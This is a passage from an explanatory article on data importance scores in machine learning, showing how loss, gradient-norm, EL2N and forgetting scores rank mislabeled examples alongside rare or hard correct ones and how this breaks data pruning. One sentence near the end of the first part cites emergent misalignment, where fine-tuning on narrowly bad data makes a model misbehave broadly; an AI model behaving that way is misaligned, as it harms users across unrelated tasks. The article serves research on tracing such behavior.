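# When data importance scores confuse useful training examples with harmful ones

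## What importance scores measure and what errors do to them

An importance score is a number that estimates how much one training example matters to the trained model. Researchers and engineers use these scores to shrink datasets, find wrong labels, set payments for data and trace a model's behavior back to the examples behind it. But an example can matter either because the model needs it or because it is wrong.

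Suppose a model learns to label pet photos from a collection of 10,000, each labeled "cat" or "dog". One photo, correctly labeled "dog", is the only one in the collection that shows a Xoloitzcuintli, a hairless breed. Another shows an ordinary tabby cat that somebody labeled "dog" by accident. Both photos are hard for the model because their labels conflict with the patterns it learns from the other photos, so a score that measures only difficulty is high for both. But a model retrained without the hairless dog is likely to get hairless dogs wrong, while one retrained without the tabby gets slightly better at cats.

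*Estimating informativeness of samples with Smooth Unique Information* (2021) shows that rare examples and mislabeled ones can both score higher than others. It scores an example by how much information it adds beyond what the rest of the data supplies. One experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, for a "pets versus deer" task with 4,000 deer, 4,000 dogs and only 200 cats, where dogs and cats shared the label "pet". The cats scored higher on average than the dogs. In other experiments, on handwritten digits and on photos of cats and dogs, mislabeled images scored higher on average than correctly labeled ones.

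### Training, loss, gradient and label noise

A model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model's outputs fit the training examples. The loss measures how badly the output for one example fits its recorded label. For classifiers, the loss is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. The loss is about 0.02 when *p* is 0.98, and about 3.9 when *p* is 0.02.

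The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. Training takes many small steps against the gradient, and one pass through all the examples is an epoch. The norm, or length, of an example's gradient measures how strongly that example pushes the parameters to change. Retraining means training again from scratch, usually on a changed dataset. It gives the most direct evidence of what an example did, but testing every example this way requires a separate training run for each one.

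Label noise means that some recorded labels are wrong. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) distinguishes three kinds. Symmetric noise flips every label with the same probability. In class-conditional noise, the probability depends on the true class, and in instance-dependent noise it also depends on the input. Most experiments add symmetric noise because it is easy to produce. In practice, blurred or ambiguous inputs are mislabeled more often than clear ones, so difficulty and error are already correlated in the data. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, describes the same problem in active learning, where a model selects the examples that people should label next. The examples closest to the model's decision boundary can be both the most informative and the ones that annotators get wrong.

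Wrong labels are common. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) traces them to hand-written labeling rules, crowd workers of uneven reliability and labels scraped from the web. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimated average error rate of 3.3% for widely used benchmarks. Rates can be far higher in other datasets. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels for CIFAR-10 that are 9% to 40% wrong, depending on how one chooses among the annotators' answers, and web labels for food photos that are 18% wrong.

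### Four kinds of example

A **mislabeled** example has a wrong recorded label or answer. This is clear for the tabby, but less clear when the input is ambiguous. George and colleagues imagine an input that has a 99% probability of belonging to one class and a 1% probability of belonging to another, and ask whether an example with the less likely label is an error. They count a label as wrong if its true probability, given the input, falls below a threshold. They add that this definition may be a poor fit for tasks where underrepresented cases matter most.

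A **rare** example has a correct label and comes from a group with very few members in the training data. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why a single rare example can be valuable. If a group makes up about one in *n* of the inputs a model will receive, a training set of *n* examples will often contain just one member, and learning that member's label is likely to improve accuracy on the whole group.

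A **complex** example comes from a group that takes a more elaborate model, or more examples, to learn. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a dataset that mixes handwritten digits with CIFAR-10 photos. The photos are the complex group, however many there are.

A **redundant** example is correct, but removing it changes little because the model can learn the same thing from other examples. In *Data Pruning*, Freese and Theunissen (2026) found they could discard roughly 90% of a standard set of handwritten digits and 40% of their CIFAR-10 training set with negligible loss of accuracy. But redundancy depends on what else is in the set. When they kept only a tiny part of the data, a random selection worked better than the examples that two popular scores ranked as most important. They suggest this is because selecting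 by score had removed nearly all the easy examples, which are redundant in a large set but necessary in a small one.

Models tend to learn mislabeled, rare and complex examples late. Maini and colleagues observe that existing measures of difficulty therefore give all three similar scores. On CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, the measures they computed from ordinary training detected the errors with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random mislabeled example above a random correctly labeled one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

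### Three questions that scores answer

Difficulty scores measure how hard an example is for the model, using the loss, the gradient norm or a related quantity such as EL2N, which measures prediction error early in training. They take little compute because they don't require retraining the model for each example. They are also unsigned, so a large value means that the example is hard for the model but doesn't show whether training on it helps.

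*What happens if this example is removed from this dataset?* The leave-one-out value answers this directly. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, write it as

φ_i = V(D) − V(D − {i}),

where D is the training set and V is the performance of a model trained on the set in parentheses, such as its accuracy on held-out examples. If accuracy is 90.0% with the hairless dog and 89.9% without it, the photo is worth 0.1 percentage points. This is a signed score: positive values mark examples that help, negative values examples that hurt. The convention varies. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) defines the value through the loss on a chosen example, with the photo minus without it, so there a positive number means harm. In what follows, positive means helpful unless a passage states otherwise. Since exact leave-one-out values cost one retraining each, many methods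 only estimate them, and *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) presents the gradient-based ones as efficient approximations of this kind.

Some scores measure what an example adds on average across many possible datasets. Suppose the collection had two nearly identical photos of the hairless dog. Removing either one would change almost nothing, so both would have a leave-one-out value near zero, but removing both would leave the model unable to recognize the breed. Averaging over smaller training sets, some of which contain only one of the two, gives each photo a positive value. *f-INE* (2025) notes that leave-one-out captures a single marginal contribution, while methods based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint reward, account for all possible subsets.

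A signed score can be interpreted only if its target is known. Ghorbani and Zou stress that the value of an example depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training data. A patient's record may be very useful to a model that predicts whether heart disease will occur but much less useful to one that predicts the age at which it starts.

### Usefulness and error in a single number

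A difficulty score is higher when the model can gain more from an example, but also when the example's label is wrong. We therefore cannot tell from a high score alone whether an example is correctly labeled and needed by the model, or mislabeled and harmful to it.

The probability that a high-scoring example is mislabeled depends partly on how many labels in the collection are wrong, which the score doesn't measure. Suppose the pet collection holds 100 rare photos with correct labels and 100 photos with wrong ones, and a score puts all 200 at the top. A photo taken at random from the top then has a one in two chance of being mislabeled. If only 10 photos had wrong labels, and the score still put them at the top with the 100 rare photos, the chance would be 1 in 11.

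Moving the cutoff does not help. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off in keeping only low-loss examples: a strict limit discards many correct but hard examples, and a loose one lets in wrong labels. Text has the same problem, because a language model's loss is high both on knowledge it has not yet learned and on junk. In *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) injected noise into a pool of training text and found that perplexity, a standard measure based on the loss, ranked the noise above all of the clean examples.

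Signed scores separate help from harm, but they do not identify errors. A score near zero can come from a redundant correct example or from a wrong label whose effect many correct neighbors cancel out. A correct example can also have a negative score if it pulls the model away from the chosen target.

### Wrong, hard and harmful

A training example can be wrong without being hard, or hard without being harmful.

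Hard examples can be correctly labeled. Confident learning flags an example when a model's predicted probabilities disagree with the example's label. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) shows some of its false alarms, including a photo of an airplane taken from inside the cockpit and a close-up of one part of an antique sewing machine. Such cases were rare in that study, but they show unusual views that a model has few other chances to learn.

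Mislabeled examples can be easy for a model to fit. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a collection of 400,000 labeled documents in which errors are frequent and follow consistent patterns, because nobody had specified the boundaries between categories. A model trained on these labels learns the mistaken convention and becomes confident in it. Random errors also become easy to fit if training goes on long enough, so how hard an example looks depends on when it is measured. After 40 epochs, the models of Li and colleagues predicted 99% to 100% of the wrong labels they had been trained on. On the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-10, the AUROC of the loss and of the gradient norm had fallen to between 0.73 and 0.76.

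Mislabeled examples that a model learns early may even do the most harm. In *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) sorted 20,000 mislabeled CIFAR-10 examples into five groups of 4,000 by how early a model learned them. They added each group separately to the same 30,000 correct examples and trained new models. The group learned earliest lowered test accuracy the most. It typically contained images such as an airplane over the sea labeled "ship", which looks enough like a ship photo to teach the model the wrong pattern from the start.

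Harmful examples can have correct labels. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) flipped some training labels, then used gradients to estimate which examples had pushed a model toward a particular mistake. For a misclassified handwritten digit, all ten of the most harmful examples had flipped labels. For a misclassified chest X-ray, only three of the ten did, compared with about two expected by chance. Some of the others were scans with odd patterns or artifacts. These counts come from one test image per dataset, so they don't show how often harmful examples have correct labels.

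A wrong training example is not necessarily harmful to a language model. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained small models on worked solutions to math problems. On grade-school problems, one model reached 29% accuracy after training on correct solutions written by people, 38% after training on a larger model's correct solutions, and 40% after training on solutions by the larger model that all ended in a wrong answer. Much of the gain over the human solutions probably comes from style, since machine-written text is closer to what the small model already produces. Correctness did matter on harder competition problems, where the larger model's correct solutions gave 23% and its wrong ones 19%. Solutions that were flawed throughout gave 8%, below the 17% from human ones. A solution with a wrong final answer often contains mostly sound steps, and labeling the whole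 solution "wrong" hides them.

### What depends on the distinction

Each use of importance scores needs a different one of these properties. Pruning data to reduce the computation needed to train again requires finding the examples that the model gains most from. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021), which introduced EL2N, cautioned that keeping only the highest-scoring examples may not be best when labels are noisy. In *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026), Horváth, Sintorn and Singh tested EL2N on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong. Keeping the quarter of examples with the highest scores gave a test accuracy of 27.5%, compared with 81.8% for a random quarter.

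Data cleaning requires finding the examples that contain errors, and removing them can improve a model considerably. When Li and colleagues retrained without the examples their detector flagged, accuracy rose by an average of 11.5 percentage points across 22 noisy settings. But George and colleagues warn that a filter that mistakes rare examples for errors makes the model worse on the groups that already had the least data.

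Paying contributors requires a value they can accept as fair, and a difficulty score would reward the people who submit the most mistakes. Some errors also matter more than others. Lin and colleagues studied wildlife records from Kenya of the kind that determine payments to landowners for conservation. The submitted labels gave a biodiversity score of 8.16, which fell to 4.94 after experts checked them. Recording cattle as a lion adds a rare species to the count, while confusing two common and closely related species barely changes it.

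Tracing a bad behavior to its source means finding the harmful training examples, so the scores should measure each example's effect on that behavior rather than on accuracy. A search for wrong labels may miss the cause. In emergent misalignment, for instance, fine-tuning a model on narrowly bad data makes it behave badly in many other contexts, and the examples responsible may be easy for the model to learn.

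## Difficulty scores: loss, gradient norm and forgetting

Researchers proposed difficulty scores on the view that a high value is a sign that the model has much to learn from an example. Their arguments are about how strongly an example affects the model during training, and a mislabeled example can also have a strong effect.

### Four scores and the case for them

The loss, −log *p*, is the simplest of these scores. Researchers measure it at one point in training or average it over many epochs.

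GraNd, short for "gradient normed", is the length of an example's gradient. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* defines it as

GraNd(x, y) = E ‖∇ℓ(x, y)‖,

where x is the input, y the recorded label and ∇ℓ the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters at a chosen moment in training. E stands for an average over training runs that start from different random parameters. The experiments used ten.

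The case for GraNd rests on a bound. In each training step, the examples in the current batch add up their gradients, and the sum moves the parameters. If we leave example *j* out of the sum, the rate at which the loss falls on any other example changes by at most

c × (length of example *j*'s gradient),

where c depends on the other example and on the step size, but not on *j*. An example with a small gradient therefore can't matter much at that step. The converse fails, as the paper concedes in a footnote: large gradients can cancel each other out, so an example with a large one may still contribute little. The bound also limits only the size of the effect. An example that slows down learning on other photos can have as long a gradient as one that speeds it up.

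EL2N is a shortcut to GraNd. For a classifier with the usual loss, an example's gradient is a sum over the classes. Each term multiplies the prediction error for one class by the gradient of the model's raw output for that class. If those output gradients are roughly perpendicular to each other and about equally long for all examples, the errors alone determine the length of the sum:

EL2N(x, y) = E ‖p(x) − y‖.

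Here p(x) is the list of predicted probabilities, and y is a list with a 1 for the recorded label and 0 everywhere else. The approximation becomes accurate after a few epochs. An early version of the paper reported that GraNd was useful even before training began, but a software bug had produced that result. The corrected version reports that scores computed before training perform poorly.

The fourth score counts forgetting events, which Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, define as switches from a correct classification of an example to an incorrect one. Checking every example after every step would take too much computation, so they check an example only when it comes up in a training batch. If the results over six epochs are wrong, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, the count is 2. Examples that the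 model never learns rank highest, as if it had forgotten them infinitely often. On CIFAR-10, 31% of the examples were learned and never forgotten in any of five runs. These tended to be obvious cases, such as a plane in a clear sky. The counts from different runs had an average correlation of 0.89, so they depend more on the data than on random variation between runs.

Toneva and colleagues suggest that the more often a model forgets an example, the more useful the example may be. They found that a model can do without many of the examples it never forgets, and they compare the often-forgotten ones to support vectors. In a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, the support vectors are the examples nearest the boundary between two classes. They determine where the boundary lies, and the rest could be deleted without moving it. But in the common version of that classifier, which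 tolerates some errors, a mislabeled point on the wrong side of the boundary is a support vector too, and a model can likewise forget a mislabeled example often. In Toneva and colleagues' own results, some of the most forgotten examples seemed to make the model worse, and they suspected that these were outliers or had wrong labels.

### The same score for an error and an unusual case

Suppose a classifier has three classes, "cat", "dog" and "rabbit", and gives a photo the probabilities (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). If the recorded label is "cat", the errors are (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05), and

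EL2N = √(0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0025) ≈ 0.12.

If the recorded label is "dog", the errors are (0.9, −0.95, 0.05), and

EL2N = √(0.81 + 0.9025 + 0.0025) ≈ 1.31.

The largest possible value is √2, or about 1.41. The loss rises in the same way, from 0.11 to 3.00.

Suppose the model gives these probabilities both to the tabby mislabeled "dog" and to the correctly labeled hairless dog. Both photos score 1.31, because the formula uses the prediction and the recorded label but not the true class. Averaging over ten runs makes the score more stable, but if most runs mistake the hairless dog for a cat, its average stays high. GraNd could differ between the two photos because it also depends on the photo itself, through the output gradients. But it doesn't use the true class either, and neither does a forgetting count, which records only whether the prediction matched the recorded label.

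### Why wrong labels usually score high

Models tend to fit patterns that many examples share before they memorize the exceptions. Pan and colleagues explain this by how gradients add up. After one small training step, the model's confidence that a photo belongs to some class changes roughly in proportion to how well the gradient the photo would have with that label lines up with the gradient of the whole batch. Correctly labeled dog photos look alike in many ways, so their gradients point in similar directions and reinforce each other. Early in training, gradients from right and wrong labels are about equally large, so while correct labels dominate, the batch pushes most photos toward their true class, including photos with a wrong recorded label. As the model fits the correct examples, their gradients shrink. The gradients from wrong labels then take over, and the model memorizes the errors.

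They checked this on CIFAR-10 with human labels, 40% of which were wrong. Early in training, the batch gradient lined up best with the true class for both correctly labeled and mislabeled photos. *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (2024) cites, in support of the same account, a 2020 proof that linear models learn correctly labeled examples faster and a later observation that in neural networks the gradients of correct and wrong labels start out pointing in opposing directions.

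When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, the model forgot the examples with changed labels most often. It forgot each of them at least once or never learned it. The same photos had much lower forgetting counts with their original labels.

In *Late Stopping*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2023) measured how well loss identifies mislabeled photos. They used 45,000 CIFAR-10 photos, 18,000 of them with random wrong labels. Of the 5,000 photos with the highest loss, 91.5% were mislabeled. Only 75.7% of the top 15,000 were, so that group included about 3,650 correctly labeled photos. Of the 10,000 photos with the lowest loss, 7.3%, or about 730, were mislabeled.

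Pan and colleagues' account suggests that some correct examples score high because few others share their pattern, and that some mislabeled examples score low because their wrong labels happen to agree with a pattern that many examples share.

### Hard examples that are not errors

In the human-labeled CIFAR-10 data, Pan and colleagues found correctly labeled dogs whose average loss over the first 30 epochs was above 1.2, as high as that of many cats mislabeled "dog". Toneva and colleagues deliberately produced a similar overlap by adding heavy random noise to the pixels of 20% of the images without changing their labels. Those images had forgetting counts much like those of images with changed labels.

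The link between difficulty and error can be even weaker in text. In *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling*, Anand, Tan and Minakova (2023) used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In their noisiest setting, they shuffled 30% of the labels. This left some labels unchanged, so 110,189 were wrong, or 20% of the data. They fine-tuned a small language model with 29 million parameters and computed three scores.

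VoG, the variance of gradients, measures how much the gradient of the model's output with respect to the input varies between saved copies of the model from different points in training. TracIn, in the form used here, adds up an example's squared gradient norm over such copies, which makes it a close relative of GraNd (and a measure of self-influence). PVI compares two models, one trained normally and one trained on empty inputs:

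PVI = log₂ p(label given the input) − log₂ p(label given nothing).

A negative value means that reading the sentences made the recorded label less likely, which suggests an error.

All three scores helped with pruning. Removing the easiest examples by VoG worked better than removing random ones when the cut was large, and removing the hardest 5% to 10% by TracIn or PVI gave a small but steady gain. The hardest examples were mislabeled no more often than random ones, so removing label errors probably doesn't explain this second result. Anand and colleagues measured the overlap between the hardest examples and the mislabeled ones with the Jaccard index, the number of examples that two sets share divided by the number in either set. It was about 0.11 for TracIn and 0.09 for PVI, compared with 0.11 for random sampling. For two sets of equal size, 0.11 means that about a fifth of the selected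 examples were mislabeled, which matches the error rate of the whole dataset. Only 6% of the mislabeled examples had negative PVI values.

VoG's overlap was also 0.11, but this is less informative because VoG removed easy examples, which would be expected to contain few errors. The results for TracIn and PVI are more surprising. They come from one dataset and one small model, and they differ from the image experiments, where high scores did identify random errors. Still, they show that a gain in accuracy after removing high-scoring examples is not evidence that those examples were wrong.

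Preference training offers a more direct test, because there an error is easy to reverse. The model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer marked as preferred. If the mark is on the worse answer, swapping the two corrects the example. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, scored the difficulty of each pair by its loss under models that had not trained on it. They split the data in half at random three times, trained a model on each half, and scored every pair with the three models that had trained on the other halves. The loss is

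−log σ(β [log π(a)/π₀(a) − log π(b)/π₀(b)]),

where *a* is the preferred answer, *b* the rejected one, π the probability under the trained model and π₀ the probability under the model before preference training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss is high when training on other pairs has moved the model toward the rejected answer. Because the scoring models never trained on the pair, they can't have lowered its loss by memorizing it.

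Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters got worse when training reached the hardest pairs. To test whether wrong labels were the cause, Gao and colleagues swapped the answers in the hardest 40% of a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, using one of these models. The decline remained. Neither mixing random pairs into every batch nor changing the learning rate removed it.

On a larger dataset, they compared two remedies. One swapped the labels only in pairs that a separate reward model, trained to rate answers, flagged as mislabeled. The other dropped the hardest half of the data. The table gives the share of test prompts on which a judge preferred the trained model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's.

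| Training data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 12.5% | 15.5% |
| All pairs, suspected errors swapped | 13.1% | 15.9% |
| Easiest half only | 28.9% | 25.3% |

The models in the last row were also trained on their pairs in order from easy to hard, but in other runs easy pairs in shuffled order worked about as well. Part of the gain probably comes from longer answers, which judges tend to favor. With a correction for length, Mistral's figure rose from 15.1% to 27.1%, and Llama's from 18.2% to 24.9%.

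If a quarter of the hardest 40% of pairs were mislabeled, swapping the labels on all of them would correct that quarter and mislabel the rest. The result therefore makes it unlikely that most of the hard pairs were mislabeled, but a minority of errors could still have caused part of the damage. The second test avoids this problem, though it can correct only the errors that the reward model identifies.

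Gao and colleagues conclude that the hard pairs are too difficult for the model to learn. As evidence, they found that a model with 3 billion parameters did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the pairs, while one with 14 billion did best on the easiest 81%. If they are right, a correct example that harms a small model can help a larger one.

Removing hard pairs can also lower a model's score on one target while raising it on another. When Mistral was trained on only the easiest half of the pairs, it scored 14.5% on grade-school math problems, compared with 30.4% when trained on all of them. Some of that gap came from correct answers in the wrong format, but many of the hard pairs were about mathematics, and adding back another 10% of the data raised the score to 28.6%.

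### Errors that look easy

Difficulty scores also miss the mislabeled photos that a model learns earliest. In 2025 experiments by Yuan and colleagues, these photos lowered accuracy the most. The researchers counted a photo as learned once the model predicted its recorded label in two consecutive epochs. At that point its loss and EL2N are usually low, so a score taken early in training ranks it with the easy, correctly labeled photos.

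To measure how closely these photos resemble the wrong class, Yuan and colleagues used the features that the network computes just before it classifies a photo. For each mislabeled photo, they divided the distance to the center of the wrong class by the distance to the center of the true class. The median ratio was 0.83 for the errors learned early and 3.92 for the rest. In the early group, 54% of the photos were closer to the wrong class than to the true one, compared with 5% of the others. A model that had first trained on 30,000 correct examples still learned the same errors fastest, which suggests that the order of learning was not just a result of early training on noisy data.

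They also estimated the harm with influence functions, which use gradients to approximate how each training example changes the loss on correctly labeled held-out photos. Positive values mean harm. The first 4,000 errors the model learned averaged 4.96, the last 4,000 averaged 3.01, and the first 4,000 correct examples averaged −2.22. An early difficulty score would therefore rank the less harmful errors at the top and the more harmful ones near the bottom. Influence estimates are approximate, but the retraining experiment supports the same conclusion.

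Removing a small number of such errors can improve test accuracy. Yuan and colleagues removed 300 early-learned photos from a training set chosen by learning time. A later stage of the model had predicted a different label for each of these photos with high confidence, and 91% of them were mislabeled. Test accuracy rose from 83.1% to 84.3%, although the share of wrong labels in the set fell only from 12.5% to 12.1%. The errors in that experiment depended on the image, as human errors often do. When the errors were random, the same procedure removed 98 photos, of which 56% were mislabeled, and accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. Tests that use random errors may therefore overstate how well difficulty scores find human labeling mistakes.

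The experiments cover only image classification. Yuan and colleagues also warn that when classes differ greatly in size or a very large share of labels is wrong, these easy errors may be hard to tell apart from correct examples of rare classes.

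## Pruning by difficulty when some labels are wrong

A pruning experiment tests whether the examples that a score ranks highest are the ones a model needs. It has five steps:

1. Train one or more models on the full training set and compute a score for every example.
2. Rank the examples by score.
3. Remove a chosen share of them, usually from the low end.
4. Train a new model on the rest, starting from new random parameters.
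5. Measure its accuracy on held-out test examples.

Researchers repeat the last three steps with increasingly large cuts and plot accuracy against the share of training data removed. Accuracy usually falls as the training set shrinks, whichever examples are removed, so they compare each result with a random subset of the same size. Freese and Theunissen averaged their scores over ten models and trained three new models at each point on the curve. For CIFAR-10, they removed 2,250 photos at a time, or 5% of the training set. When they added wrong labels, they changed only the training data, so the test still measured accuracy on the true classes.

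For the same number of epochs, a model trained on a quarter of the data takes only a quarter as many training steps. Horváth and colleagues therefore trained on their quarter-size sets for four times as many epochs. This makes the comparison with full training fairer, but it gives up the saving in computation that usually motivates pruning.

### The window that leaves out the top

*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* reported that a model trained on the half of CIFAR-10 with the highest EL2N scores was as accurate as one trained on all of it. This doesn't show that the highest-scoring photos are the most useful. To test that, the researchers ranked the photos by EL2N after 10 epochs and trained on a window covering 40% of the ranking, starting at the easy, low-scoring end and moving the window up.

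Accuracy rose as the window moved toward harder photos, then fell when the window included the hardest ones. The best window left out about 500 of the hardest photos, or 1% of the training set. After the researchers replaced 10% of the labels with random ones, the best window shifted toward easier photos and left out more of the hardest ones. The effect was weaker when they kept a larger share of the data.

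The highest-scoring photos included unusual members of their class, photos with odd angles or backgrounds, and mislabeled photos. Together they did more harm than good at that pruning level, but the experiment doesn't show which of them caused the harm. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* therefore recommends using a validation set to choose both ends of the window. It advises caution about excluding high-scoring examples without one, since some may be the only members of a rare group.

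### How many errors the kept set must contain

Horváth and colleagues proved that a score's ability to detect errors limits how many errors pruning removes. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 photos in the pet collection have wrong labels, and we keep the 2,500 photos with the highest scores.

A random quarter would contain about 250 wrong labels and 2,250 correct ones, leaving about 750 wrong labels among the photos removed. Suppose the quarter ranked highest by a score had the same composition. Each of its 2,250 correctly labeled photos would outrank each of the 750 mislabeled photos removed, which makes 2,250 × 750 = 1,687,500 pairs. The collection has 9,000 × 1,000 = 9 million pairs of one correct and one mislabeled photo, so the correct photo would rank higher in at least 18.75% of them, and the score's AUROC for detecting wrong labels couldn't exceed 0.8125.

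If the kept quarter had fewer than 250 errors, it would contain more correct photos and leave out more mislabeled ones. There would then be more pairs in which a kept correct photo scores above a discarded mislabeled one, so the highest possible AUROC would fall. A score with an AUROC above 0.8125 must therefore keep more than 250 errors in its top quarter, which is more than a random quarter would contain on average.

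In general, let ε be the share of labels that are wrong, α the share of examples kept, A the AUROC, and c the number of wrong labels kept, divided by the size of the whole dataset. Counting the pairs gives

(α − c)(ε − c) ≤ (1 − A) ε(1 − ε).

Counting pairs in the opposite order gives an upper limit on the errors kept:

c(1 − ε − α + c) ≤ A ε(1 − ε).

If the AUROC, A, is at least 1 − α(1 − α), the kept set is no cleaner than a random one. If A is at most α(1 − α), the kept set is no dirtier than a random one. When α is 0.25, these thresholds are 0.8125 and 0.1875. Between them, the AUROC alone doesn't determine whether the kept set is cleaner or dirtier than a random one. The share of wrong labels in the dataset doesn't affect the thresholds.

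If a score ranks every mislabeled example above every correctly labeled one (A = 1), the share of errors in the kept set is the smaller of 1 and ε/α. With 10% of labels wrong and a quarter of the examples kept, that share is 0.10/0.25, or 40%. In the pet collection, all 1,000 mislabeled photos would be among the 2,500 kept.

Keeping the highest-scoring examples therefore works worse when the score is better at detecting label errors. Averaging over more models can add to this problem. Horváth and colleagues ranked photos by their loss and averaged the ranks over several models. As the number of models grew to 32, the average rank's AUROC for detecting label errors rose from 0.90 to 0.98.

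They also tested the bound on CIFAR-10 with human labels chosen by majority vote, 9% of which were wrong. EL2N had an AUROC of 0.92, so the two inequalities imply that between 23% and 36% of the labels in the top quarter by EL2N score must be wrong. The measured share was 31%.

The theorem doesn't show that difficulty scores always fail. In the sentence-pair experiments by Anand and colleagues, the hardest examples were mislabeled about as often as random ones. A score that does so poorly at separating mislabeled examples from correct ones would probably fall between the thresholds. The bound also applies only to the number of errors kept, not their effect on accuracy.

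Another part of the theorem covers importance sampling, in which training visits high-scoring examples more often instead of removing the others. Let x be the average score of the mislabeled examples divided by the average score of the whole dataset. If the chance of visiting an example is proportional to its score plus a constant, the share of visits that go to wrong labels is exactly

ε (x + ξ)/(1 + ξ),

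where ξ is that constant divided by the average score. With 10% wrong labels, x = 3 and ξ = 0.1, wrong labels receive 28% of the visits.

When Horváth and colleagues changed the labels of the quarter of CIFAR-10 photos with the largest gradients, sampling by gradient norm chose those photos 83% of the time, and the resulting model did no better than guessing. But sampling mislabeled examples more often doesn't always reduce accuracy, because importance sampling gives frequently sampled examples less weight each time, which leaves the average update unchanged. When 10% of the labels were wrong at random, the same sampler chose the mislabeled examples 5.9 times as often as ordinary training did, yet accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 87.8% for ordinary training. Pruning doesn't make this correction, so it can remove correct examples entirely while leaving mislabeled ones at full weight.

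### What happens to accuracy

The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Horváth and colleagues' experiments, including the collapse in accuracy under EL2N pruning when 10% of labels have random errors. The last column is for the quarter of examples that looked easiest by AUM, a score based on how strongly the model favors the recorded label during training.

| Training labels | Random quarter | Hardest quarter (EL2N) | Easiest quarter (AUM) |
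|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.8% | 83.6% | 80.6% |
| 10% wrong at random | 81.8% | 27.5% | 82.9% |
| Human majority vote, 9% wrong | 83.4% | 48.0% | 78.2% |
| Human, worst of three answers, 40% wrong | 62.3% | 5.4% | 76.9% |

The first row shows that even with the original labels, the hardest quarter gave a worse model than a random quarter, so label errors are not the only problem. On CIFAR-100, which is the same size but has 100 classes, the hardest quarter gave 30.6% accuracy, compared with 63.1% for a random quarter. But on CIFAR-10, adding 10% random label errors widened the gap from 4 points to 54.

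Before training the final models, Horváth and colleagues recorded their prediction that EL2N would do worse than random selection on both sets of human labels. In the noisier set, 92% of the examples in the quarter of the data that EL2N selected had wrong labels. The model trained on that quarter was 5.4% accurate, below the 10% expected from guessing, because people tend to confuse the same pairs of classes and the model learned their mistakes.

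Freese and Theunissen found a similar collapse with 30% wrong labels. They used CIFAR-10, handwritten digits and an artificial dataset of 10,000 points from ten overlapping clusters. They compared each example's rank before and after changing the labels. Examples with changed labels moved toward the top, so pruning from the bottom removed them last. The other examples tended to keep their order. Among the changed examples, those that were hardest with their correct labels tended to rank somewhat lower afterward, so errors on unusual inputs may be harder to find.

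Wrong labels may also disturb the scores of correctly labeled examples. *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) pruned CIFAR-100 using scores computed from labels that a model had guessed, and these had a rank correlation of 0.66 with scores computed from the true labels. Among photos whose labels the model had guessed correctly, the correlation was 0.82, though some of the gap from a perfect correlation of 1 may be ordinary variation between training runs. When the researchers corrupted 10% to 50% of the labels and pruned half the data, the errors changed the ranking, the examples kept and the final accuracy.

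Correcting labels during training doesn't make up for bad pruning. In *Robust Data Pruning under Label Noise via Maximizing Re-labeling Accuracy*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2023) started with a human-labeled version of CIFAR-10 in which about 18% of labels were wrong, and kept 20% of the examples. When they kept those with the highest GraNd scores, 67.5% of the labels in the subset were wrong. Training on this subset with SOP+, a method that tries to correct wrong labels, gave 24.2% accuracy, compared with 87.5% for a random subset. Such methods rely on similar examples with correct labels, and the GraNd subset had few.

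Results differ for pruning by forgetting counts. In Freese and Theunissen's experiments, it failed, as did pruning by EL2N. In Horváth and colleagues' experiments, with 10% random label errors, training on the quarter of examples with the most forgetting gave 82.2% accuracy, slightly above training on a random quarter. In the subset that Park and colleagues chose by forgetting, 17% of the labels were wrong, about the same as in the full dataset.

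Training length may explain part of the difference. A model can forget a wrong label only after learning it, and learning it usually takes many epochs. Freese and Theunissen counted forgetting over 200 epochs, Horváth and colleagues over 40, and Park and colleagues over 10. It also matters how examples that the model never learns are ranked. Toneva and colleagues rank them at the top, which moves many wrong labels there.

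### Why an example's worth depends on the rest of the data

One more photo of an ordinary tabby teaches a model almost nothing if the collection already has 10,000 pet photos, but in a collection of 20 it may be one of the few that show what a cat looks like. A photo of a hairless dog is more useful once the model can already recognize most dogs.

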